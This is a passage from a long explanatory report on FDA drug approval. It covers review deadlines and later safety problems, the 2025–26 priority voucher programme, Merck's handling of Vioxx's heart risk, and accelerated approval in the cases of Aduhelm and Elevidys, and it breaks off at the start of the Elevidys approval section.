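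In 2012, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the association again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which analysed approvals over a longer period. They counted several kinds of problems after approval, including withdrawals, severe warnings and FDA safety alerts. In supplementary tests, they matched drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Approvals still bunched before deadlines, and those drugs still had more problems. The team links the problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths, though measuring that harm was not the study's main aim.

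Carpenter and colleagues explain the pattern by how visible an agency's failures are. Everyone notices a missed deadline, and the agency soon faces consequences, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. They also looked at meetings of the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it consults on difficult drugs. The evidence suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of a review, when staff decide what the label should warn about and how doctors should manage the risks. If so, a deadline could do harm even if the decision to approve was right.

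Another explanation is that the drugs were different. Reviewers may approve the easy ones early and argue about the difficult ones until the last moment, so more of the difficult drugs would be approved just before the deadline even if nobody hurried. The 2008 comparison group counts against this explanation because it included drugs approved after their deadlines, which probably included the most difficult applications. Matching also helps, but only for differences that the researchers could measure. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established. The link to safety problems held up in a second analysis, but its size remains uncertain, and the researchers caution about inferring causes from observational data.

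A broader comparison points in the same direction but is less reliable. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (*Health Affairs*, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law, following them for up to 16 years. The share that received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons rose from 21.2% of drugs approved before the law to 26.7% of those approved after it, an increase of about a quarter.

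The researchers say they could not establish that the law caused the increase, and other things changed at the same time. In 1993 the FDA launched MedWatch, which made it easier for doctors to report side effects. The agency may also have become more willing to require warnings, and companies were developing different kinds of drugs. Any of these could have raised the figure even if reviews had not sped up. Carpenter's comparison between drugs approved under the same law is less affected by such changes.

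Economists who studied review speed directly also disagreed. Mary Olson reported in 2008 that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects. In a paper published the same year, Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link after accounting for other differences between drugs, such as their novelty.

Even if deadlines cause some harm, patients may gain more from receiving useful drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that later left the market was about 56,000 years. That limit leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, but it would take a great deal of such harm to cancel the benefit. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge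 that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

If the trouble does arise in the final weeks, the FDA could reduce it without slowing every review. The agency can already extend a deadline by three months when a company submits a major amendment to its application. A similar extension for unfinished safety warnings would delay only the drugs that needed it.

### The priority vouchers

In June 2025, under then-commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which it said would shorten a drug's review from about 10–12 months to one or two. By the estimates used earlier, launching six months sooner is worth about $90 million in sales for an average drug and close to $5 billion for one that sells $10 billion a year.

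According to the FDA's *FAQs*, the one- to two-month review begins only after a pre-submission period of about 60 days and a shortened check that the application is complete. Part of the time saved therefore comes from doing work earlier, but reviewers still have much less time than usual. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told the Associated Press that a review of one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent".

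The time a review needs depends on the drug. In Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's drug centre until December 2025, says a trial of 50 dying patients takes far less time to review than an application covering 5,000 people with a mild disease. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, calls the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" in RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a June 2026 conference.

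#### Who gets a voucher

Mondaq's *FDA Announces Public Hearing And Opportunity To Comment* (2026) lists five grounds, any one of which can qualify a drug. The drug may help in a public health crisis, offer a breakthrough treatment or meet a large unmet medical need, or the company may move production to the United States or make the drug more affordable. The last two may be worthwhile aims, but neither makes a drug's safety data easier to review. A group of critics writing through the consumer organisation CSPI (2026) objected to the use of priorities outside the FDA's remit and to the danger that the short timetable poses to consumers.

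In *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Perrone (2026) used interviews with seven current or recently departed FDA staff to describe how the agency awarded the vouchers. Companies could apply with a 350-word statement. Senior officials also approached some companies, and staff had to work out how to give a voucher to a firm that hadn't asked for one. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs, staff hurried to vet vouchers for both in time for President Trump's news conference. The programme was meant to begin with no more than five drugs, but by January 2026 it had 18.

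User-fee deadlines apply to every company, whereas a voucher helps one company overtake others. Because a voucher can determine which of two rivals launches first, it gives firms a reason to court the officials who award them. Vouchers may also slow the review of drugs that don't have one. Janet Woodcock, another former senior FDA official, told Bloomberg Law that the burden fell on the review staff and probably on all the other applications. The agency had few staff to spare, having lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 in 2026, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

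Politicians have pressed the FDA to hurry before, most visibly over COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, but the vouchers gave political appointees a formal part in the process. In April 2026, after Trump issued an executive order on psychedelic drugs, the agency awarded three vouchers for psychedelic and related treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, argued that this fitted a pattern of political influence over scientific review (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, 2026). The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) reports that public health experts, industry and agency staff have raised concerns about the programme.

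#### Who approves the drug

Perrone's sources said that a committee of senior officials, led by the FDA's chief medical officer, Vinay Prasad, voted on approvals, and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a different account, in which review teams make independent recommendations and discuss them with a council, and the relevant FDA centre decides by its normal procedures. The accounts disagree about who made the final decision, but the FDA may be describing the process on paper and Perrone's sources the same process in practice.

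According to Perrone's sources, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the voucher programme because he doubted that it was legal. After he left in November 2025, Sara Brenner, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, was due to take over the responsibility but declined after looking into the legal implications. A deputy to Prasad took it on. Congress had approved the FDA's earlier programmes for speeding up reviews, but not this one. Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the commissioner has broad power to reorganise reviews, but that a later administration could easily abolish a programme with so little basis in regulation.

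A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the FDA, said the programme put rigorous scientific review first and that reviewers could adjust its timelines as needed.

#### What the reviewers did with the deadlines

Lilly's obesity pill shows how competition between companies can affect a drug's review. Novo Nordisk had won approval for a rival pill in December 2025. Two people involved in the Lilly review told Perrone that the company had expected approval within two months, without the usual 60-day check for missing information. Lilly asked for a one-week check, and it and the regulator settled on two weeks. One of the two people said that important data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official had told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Kelsey had used the same kind of check for missing information to hold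 up Kevadon.

These accounts come from anonymous staff, some of whom had lost colleagues or left the agency themselves, and the health department declined to discuss the details. But reviewers could still resist the timetable. In January 2026 Reuters reported from internal documents that the FDA had delayed decisions on four voucher drugs, including Lilly's pill. It delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death that reviewers considered related to treatment. It also delayed bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, because of doubts about one measure of its benefit and concerns that people might abuse it. Two regulatory experts told Reuters that the delays were reassuring.

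The FDA later rejected bitopertin. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the agency had approved four other voucher drugs by March 2026, all within two months. One was a combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut the risk of death by 54 per cent in a phase 3 trial. Patients with that disease could benefit greatly from getting the combination several months sooner.

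Those first approvals are a poor test of whether two months is enough for an unfamiliar drug. At least three of the four used active ingredients that the FDA already knew. These were the myeloma combination, a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, and a long-acting form of an antibiotic that the agency had first approved in 2002. Perrone's sources said that staff had put forward some early candidates because they could review them quickly.

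It is also too early to say whether voucher drugs will prove less safe. In November 2026 the first had been on the market for less than a year, while the *Health Affairs* comparison followed drugs for up to 16 years. Public Citizen points out that drugs approved through the FDA's older expedited routes have had a 48 per cent higher rate of safety-related label changes than other drugs. But those routes, which include accelerated approval, are mostly for drugs that treat serious diseases, and companies often test such drugs on fewer patients. The difference may be due as much to limited evidence at approval as to fast review.

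Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* reported in January 2026 that several large firms were hesitating to join the FDA's priority voucher program, although more than half a dozen had joined. Executives and advisers feared that a two-month review would carry less weight in court if patients later suffered serious side effects. A lawyer explained that if judges stopped trusting the warnings the FDA had required, manufacturers would bear more responsibility for warning patients. Companies gain sales when the FDA is quick, but the agency's reputation for being thorough also helps protect them in court, and using a voucher could weaken that protection.

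#### The position in late 2026

Makary resigned in May 2026. In November, BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report, based on six anonymous sources and internal documents, that the FDA had shelved the programme. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and the council of political appointees had stopped its work. An FDA spokesperson denied that the pilot had ended and said career staff were still reviewing the drugs that held vouchers.

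By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, five of them since Makary's departure. It had rejected one, bitopertin, and nine were still waiting. According to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, career scientists had taken back control of the timetable, and those nine might return to standard reviews of 10 to 12 months. The nine included all three treatments that received vouchers after Trump's order on psychedelics.

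The agency still had no permanent head. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November (Los Angeles Times, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). On 1 December, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that the next acting commissioner would be Sara Brenner, the official who, by Perrone's account, had declined to sign the voucher approvals. Congress must decide by the end of September 2027 whether to renew the user fees and, with them, the ordinary review deadlines.

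## Vioxx and Celebrex: two rival painkillers and a missing heart trial

The FDA can assess only the trials that a company has run, however long it spends on a review. When the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, the manufacturer, Merck, had run no trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in people with colon polyps showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then US pharmacies had dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions for the drug.

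### The race for a painkiller that spared the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 promotes pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so people who take these drugs for years risk ulcers and bleeding. In the 1990s several companies looked for a drug that would block only COX-2. Searle developed Celebrex, which it sold with Pfizer, and Merck developed Vioxx. The FDA approved Celebrex in December 1998 and Vioxx less than five months later.

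Much of what the public knows about Merck's side of the race comes from *John McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc* (2008), in which the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, ruled on Merck's appeal against two verdicts. The judges set out the facts as a jury could have found them for the plaintiffs and said little about Merck's defence, though much of their account rests on the company's own e-mails. Merck was about to lose its patents on six major drugs and needed replacements. It competed intensely with Pfizer to launch first and win the larger share of the market.

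Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11 per cent of Merck's total, according to *Merck's Vioxx-A Widely Used Arthritis Drug Is Withdrawn* (Kolata, 2004). Merck also paid its sales staff to beat Celebrex. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a Democratic congressman's memo based on more than 20,000 pages of company documents, describes bonuses of $2,000 each time Vioxx's market share passed 51, 55 and 61 per cent.

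Neither drug relieved pain noticeably better than the cheap older ones, so the reason to pay more was that the new drugs were supposed to be safer for the stomach. But both labels carried the same stomach warning as the older drugs, and each firm needed a large trial to change it. Merck's briefing for FDA advisers, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), describes the trial's purpose as "definitive proof" of better stomach safety and a change to the label. Celebrex's makers ran a similar trial, CLASS. Merck asked the FDA for a faster review than usual, but the agency refused because it wanted outside experts to consider both drugs together.

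### Heart risk before approval

The hormone thromboxane makes platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, stick together, and the hormone prostacyclin prevents this. In a study that Merck funded, Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found that Vioxx sharply reduced signs of prostacyclin production but left thromboxane unchanged. He suggested that this imbalance could lead to heart attacks and strokes. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that he had to fight off requests to tone down his conclusion.

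In May 1998 Merck's outside scientific advisers recommended that it collect data on heart attacks and strokes in all its Vioxx trials. Merck then set up panels of independent specialists to check each reported case, but too late to cover the main approval trials, which had enrolled about 5,400 people with osteoarthritis. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), the rate of serious clotting problems among patients on Vioxx was 0.92 times the rate among patients on older painkillers. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the drug might have halved the risk or raised it by two thirds.

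Most of the Vioxx trials were short, and they excluded people who had recently had heart trouble. Fewer than 300 patients had taken the highest dose, 50 milligrams a day, for more than six months. Maria Villalba, the FDA's reviewer, noticed more heart and clotting problems with Vioxx than with a placebo, but the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. She wrote that answering the question would take a larger database. The FDA approved Vioxx the same day, with no heart warning on the label.

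### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck began enrolling patients in VIGOR in January 1999, before the FDA approved Vioxx. Merck gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. The FDA had asked for the high dose. Half the patients stayed in the trial for nine months or more, and none could take aspirin. Merck did not include a placebo group because the patients needed pain relief.

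| | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeds and perforations, per 100 patients a year | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Patients with a confirmed serious clotting event | 45 | 19 |
| Heart attacks | 20 | 4 |

Merck had shown that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, but patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, not that Vioxx had caused them. Like aspirin, naproxen stops platelets from sticking together, and Merck's laboratory studies suggested that two doses a day kept this effect going around the clock, unlike ibuprofen or diclofenac. The company also had early results from trials in Alzheimer's patients, in which people on Vioxx had slightly fewer clotting problems than people on a placebo.

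No trial had shown that naproxen protects the heart, however, and it would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to explain the difference between the two groups. The cardiologist Eric Topol, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that aspirin prevents only about a quarter. If naproxen prevented the same share, a group taking neither drug would have had five or six heart attacks, and Vioxx patients would still have had nearly four times as many.

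Merck replied that the numbers were so small that naproxen's true effect could be about as large as aspirin's. For all clotting events together, the lower end of the confidence interval does correspond to a reduction of only 28 per cent. But without a placebo group, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from naproxen and how much from Vioxx. Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues in January 2001 that it was impossible to prove naproxen explained the whole difference.

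Merck had also stopped counting heart problems in the VIGOR trial a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 therefore left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. Merck had reported them to the FDA in October, and the journal's editors later wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about them well before publication.

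### The heart trial that Merck discussed

Scolnick wanted a heart trial as soon as he saw the VIGOR results. In April 2000 he proposed one with 20,000 osteoarthritis patients, half taking Vioxx and half taking Tylenol (paracetamol), with safety as the main outcome. Patients who needed low-dose aspirin could take it. He wrote that Merck would not know for sure what was going on until it ran this study.

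Merck's research and marketing executives met that May to consider a heart trial and decided against it, *The New York Times* reported in November 2004. Scientists doubted they could run a large enough trial. A slide prepared for the meeting listed commercial objections: there was no compelling marketing need, the results would come too late for the critical sales period, and the trial would send an unfavourable message about the drug.

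By July 2001 the company's planners had estimated how the label's wording on heart risk would affect sales in 2006. As a baseline, they assumed that the risk would appear under "precautions". They estimated that milder wording would raise sales by 25 per cent and that putting the risk in the more prominent "warnings" section would halve them. In October the FDA proposed a warning, and Scolnick called the draft "ugly cubed". After six months of negotiation, the new label gave the VIGOR results in detail but put the advice about heart patients under precautions.

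In September 2001, Scolnick told colleagues that a heart trial was the only essential study for Vioxx. By February 2002, Merck had sent Harvard Medical School a letter of intent for a trial called VALOR, in patients who had recently had a heart attack or severe chest pain from blocked arteries, but it never ran the trial.

Merck later gave the FDA three reasons for rejecting this design. First, the patients were medically unstable, and Vioxx might cause bleeding or fluid retention. Second, they would all need aspirin, which could hide any tendency of Vioxx to cause clots. Third, it was unclear what the results would mean for ordinary arthritis patients. A long placebo trial in ordinary arthritis patients would have required them to go without pain relief. Scolnick's successor, Peter Kim, said such a trial would have been difficult to enrol, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

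These were reasonable objections to VALOR and to a placebo trial in arthritis. They are weaker against Scolnick's first proposal, in which ordinary arthritis patients would have taken paracetamol. Merck instead planned to combine heart data from three placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx against colon polyps, colon cancer and prostate cancer, with more than 25,000 patients in all. This plan would have answered the question well, and each trial might also have opened a new market for the drug. But the largest trial began only in 2003 and was due to last six years.

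In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol criticises both Merck and the FDA, arguing that the agency could have ordered a heart trial but never did. The FDA had considerable influence while it negotiated the label, but it had limited legal power to require new trials of drugs already on sale until Congress expanded that power in 2007, partly because of Vioxx.

### APPROVe and the dispute over earlier evidence

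The answer came from APPROVe, the polyp trial, to which Merck had added a heart-safety outcome. It compared 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day with a placebo, so the naproxen explanation could not apply. On 23 September 2004 the trial's outside monitoring board warned Merck of a problem. Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that 45 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx (3.5 per cent) had suffered a heart attack or another serious clotting event, compared with 25 of 1,299 on the placebo (1.9 per cent). Merck withdrew the drug a week later, and its shares fell 27 per cent in a day.

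Kim described the finding as unexpected and said the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Merck had seen a similar pattern in its Alzheimer's trials in 2003. During the first 18 months, 16 patients on Vioxx and 32 on the placebo had serious clotting events. After that, 26 patients on Vioxx and 16 on the placebo had them. Merck attributed the change to chance because the two groups had similar rates overall and its other trials showed no such trend.

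In November 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that Merck could have recognised the danger four years earlier. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in date order and recalculates the combined result each time. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among about 20,000 patients, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Jüni and his colleagues judged that the added risk was substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. They also found it in short trials, contrary to Merck's claim that there was no added risk in the first 18 months.

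Merck contested the study in court. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, its reply to another critical article, it pointed out that about 60 trials in its original application had shown no significant evidence of clotting problems. Its own combined analyses, which kept naproxen separate from other comparison drugs, found a difference only against naproxen. That finding is the main weakness of the case for earlier detection. VIGOR had 24 heart attacks, so it probably supplied nearly half of the 52, and anyone who believed that naproxen's protective effect explained VIGOR's result could discount them. Jüni and colleagues answered that other studies showed at most a small benefit from naproxen, too small to explain VIGOR.

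### Estimates of harm, and what Merck paid

According to the most widely cited estimate, which Waxman repeats, Vioxx may have caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks and other serious complications in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says that the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated up to 120,000 events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. Researchers calculate such figures by multiplying the extra risk seen in studies by the number of people who took the drug, rather than by counting individual cases.

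Any estimate of the extra cases depends heavily on how soon the risk begins. If Merck was right that it begins only after 18 months, most users stopped before they were in danger, and the true number is much lower. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) suggests a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, by applying APPROVe's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients to 80 million users. Many users took Vioxx for far less time than the trial patients, so this figure is probably much too high.

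In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of Vioxx lawsuits (Los Angeles Times, 2008). It later paid $950 million to settle federal criminal and civil cases over its marketing of the drug, and $830 million to shareholders. The three settlements total about $6.6 billion, which is more than two and a half years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. Merck sold the drug for over five years, and sales exceeded $2 billion a year for most of that time.

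The main settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each of the estimated 88,000 to 140,000 people injured, though many never filed a claim and others disputed that estimate. Merck also won most of the early trials. By June 2008, 18 plaintiffs had taken their cases to trial and only three judgments against the company still stood, according to Merck's count in Claims Journal's *N.J. Court Dismisses Vioxx Medical Monitoring Suit* (2008). The lawsuits were costly, but Merck paid for them years after it had made its decisions about testing.

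### Whether Merck believed Vioxx was safe

The former judge John Martin led an investigation by a law firm that Merck's board had hired. After 20 months, the firm concluded in 2006 that senior managers had acted with integrity. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* reports that the investigators found no basis for the claim that managers had knowingly endangered patients for profit, though they criticised public statements that played down the risk. In *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could be surprised by such a conclusion from the company's own lawyers.

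Some of the evidence supports Merck's account. The company sent the VIGOR results to the FDA within weeks, and it withdrew Vioxx without waiting for an order. In February 2001 Scolnick told colleagues that he had been sick at the thought of harming patients but was "no longer worried" given the new data. Seven months later, however, he still considered a heart trial essential.

Merck's sales methods are harder to reconcile with that account. Waxman describes a "Cardiovascular Card" that Merck's staff showed to doctors after VIGOR. The card omitted the trial and implied that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. An FDA reviewer told congressional staff that the relevance of the card's data to heart safety was "nonexistent". In September 2001 the agency warned Merck that its promotion misrepresented the drug's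 safety.

Merck's managers could have believed in the drug and still had a reason not to test it. Doctors were already prescribing Vioxx on the assumption that it was safe for the heart, so a good result would mostly have confirmed what buyers thought. The planners' forecast shows that a good result might still have brought some gain. If a good result had won the milder label and a bad one had led to a warning, Merck would have expected to gain from the trial only if it put the chance of a good result above about two in three, even before counting the trial's cost and the years of waiting. Merck could also negotiate for an acceptable label without running the trial, and it did.

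Celebrex eventually had the dedicated heart trial that Vioxx never did. After another polyp trial found that high doses of Celebrex also raised heart risk, the FDA required a boxed warning and a trial to study that risk. Pfizer, which by then owned the drug, paid for it. The trial, PRECISION, began in 2006 and compared moderate doses of Celebrex with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 24,000 arthritis patients with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2016 the researchers reported that Celebrex was no worse for the heart than either drug. However, more than two thirds of the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug, which made any difference harder to detect.

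## Drugs sold before their confirmatory trials: Aduhelm and Elevidys

Celebrex had been on sale for nearly 18 years when the results of its heart trial came out. Under accelerated approval, the FDA plans from the start for a company to sell a drug before it finishes testing it, so that patients with serious diseases can get it years sooner.

### How accelerated approval works

The procedure grew out of the AIDS crisis. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and most untreated patients fall ill only years after infection, when few of these cells remain. A trial that counts illnesses and deaths can therefore take years, but a blood test shows within months whether a drug has raised the CD4 count. In October 1991 the FDA approved the HIV drug didanosine largely on CD4 counts, while longer trials were still running. The agency made this approach a formal procedure in 1992, and Congress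 wrote it into law in 1997.

A CD4 count is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for what matters to patients, such as living longer. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. To grant accelerated approval, the FDA must find that the drug treats a serious disease, offers an advantage over existing treatments, and has an effect on the surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial that tests for that benefit directly, on a timetable agreed with the agency. If the trial succeeds, the FDA can convert the approval to a traditional one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval but doesn't have to.

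A drug can improve a surrogate measure without helping patients, and may even harm them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 people on the drugs died, against 26 on the placebo. In a large European trial reported in the early 1990s, starting the HIV drug AZT before symptoms appeared raised patients' CD4 counts but did not help them live longer.

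Once a drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from finishing its confirmatory trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug earns $500 million a year under accelerated approval. Sales would rise to $600 million if the trial succeeded and fall to zero if it failed. If the company puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, finishing the trial would lower its expected sales to $360 million a year, so it gains $140 million in expected sales from each year of delay. If it could sell nothing until the trial succeeded, each year of delay would instead cost it $360 million in expected sales. With these figures, a company already selling its drug gains from a quick answer only if it is more than 83 per cent sure of success.

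The trial also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to risk receiving a placebo. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. American doctors soon prescribed it widely, and the company recruited most of its trial participants abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena the following year, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

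### The case for early access

Patients can gain from early approval, as they did with the leukaemia drug Gleevec. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in May 2001, after a review of about ten weeks, because it reduced or eliminated the cancerous cells in many patients whose previous treatment had failed. By then its maker, Novartis, had enrolled 1,106 newly diagnosed patients in a trial comparing it with the standard interferon-based treatment. Of those who started on Gleevec, an estimated 89 per cent were alive after five years, compared with 57 per cent of patients on interferon in earlier trials. The patients in those earlier trials may have differed in other ways, but few doctors doubted that Gleevec was much better. The FDA did not convert the original approval to a regular one until December 2003, and many patients would have died without the drug if they had had to wait until then.

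As the AIDS protests showed, patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty to get treatment earlier. Companies also say that sales can pay for further research, which matters most to small firms with no other product. A rare disease may have too few patients for a large trial, and parents may be unwilling to let a child spend a year on a placebo while the disease advances.

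These arguments are strongest when the confirmatory trial is well under way, as it was with Gleevec, because patients then don't have to rely on an unproven surrogate for long. If the drug doesn't work, they suffer its side effects without any benefit and may pass up a trial of a better treatment.

### Aduhelm

In 2015 the US company Biogen began two trials of Aduhelm, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The trials had the same design and enrolled about 3,300 people with mild dementia or the milder memory problems that precede it. Biogen stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed.

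The committee had used data up to December 2018. When Biogen added later results, the two trials no longer agreed. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, patients on the high dose declined very slightly faster than those on a placebo. Biogen argued that more patients in the favourable trial had received the full high dose for long enough for it to work. That could be right, but Biogen found this explanation after seeing the results, and the normal way to test it would have been another trial.

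#### How the firm and the regulator worked together

The FDA instead agreed to examine the data jointly with Biogen. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), based on more than 500,000 pages of documents, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting in July 2019. At least 66 of these had no official record.

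The FDA and Biogen also wrote a single briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and put it in the company's section. The agency's statisticians, who doubted that the drug worked, saw the draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

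An internal FDA review concluded that the agency's close contact with the company was appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment, but that the joint document was not, because the agency's own staff disagreed so strongly. Such contact can often improve a trial or clear up a technical point, but the joint document made it hard for the advisers to tell the regulator's view from the applicant's.

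In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

#### A change of pathway

Until April 2021 the FDA was considering Aduhelm for traditional approval. On 7 April a council of senior FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, with amyloid as the surrogate, and it granted that approval on 7 June. It had not presented that option to the advisers or the council. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and the agency had written in its published guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA told the committees that it had since seen data on two other antibodies, in which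 clearing amyloid was associated with slower decline. The head of its biostatistics office still opposed approval of any kind, and three of the advisers resigned in protest.

The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029, just over eight years, to complete a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm. The company hoped to earn a great deal by then. It set the price at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual sales could peak at $18 billion. Some of its plans allowed more than $3.3 billion for sales and marketing between 2020 and 2024, over two and a half times what it had spent on developing the drug. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Biogen staff had worried about this, but the company accepted the wording and asked the FDA to narrow it only after public criticism. Patients also faced a known risk of brain swelling or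 bleeding, which appeared on the scans of about 40 per cent of those on the high dose. It usually caused no symptoms, but occasionally caused serious ones.

#### Why Aduhelm failed anyway

Biogen expected more than 85 per cent of Aduhelm patients to be on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and many insurers refused to pay for it. Aduhelm brought in $3 million in 2021. Biogen halved the price, but in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for patients in approved studies, and within weeks the company dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug.

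Because Aduhelm had few sales to protect, Biogen had little reason to delay the trial, but also little reason to pay for it. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the company expected in 2022 to finish the trial in October 2026, nearly three years before the FDA's deadline. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial early. It said the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness. It moved the money to lecanemab, a similar antibody it was developing with the Japanese company Eisai. Because the trial ended early, nobody knows whether Aduhelm slowed the disease.

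The trial results for lecanemab lend some support to the FDA's judgement about amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people, those who took the drug declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference was only 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, however, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. The results were already available when the FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, and it granted traditional approval six months later.

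The Aduhelm decision also changed what rivals thought they needed to prove. Within three weeks, Eli Lilly said it would seek accelerated approval for its own amyloid antibody, donanemab. The FDA rejected that application in January 2023 because too few patients had taken the drug for a year. It approved donanemab in 2024, after a large trial showed that the drug slowed patients' decline.

### Elevidys

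Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that almost always affects boys. Their bodies make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Elevidys, made by the US company Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of the protein, micro-dystrophin, into muscle cells. Patients receive a single infusion, which costs $3.2 million.

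Accelerated approval is riskier for a gene therapy than for a pill, because patients can stop taking a pill if its confirmatory trial fails, but a gene therapy can't be undone. The infusion also leaves patients with antibodies to the virus, which will usually prevent them from receiving another gene therapy that uses a similar virus.

#### Approval against the reviewers' advice

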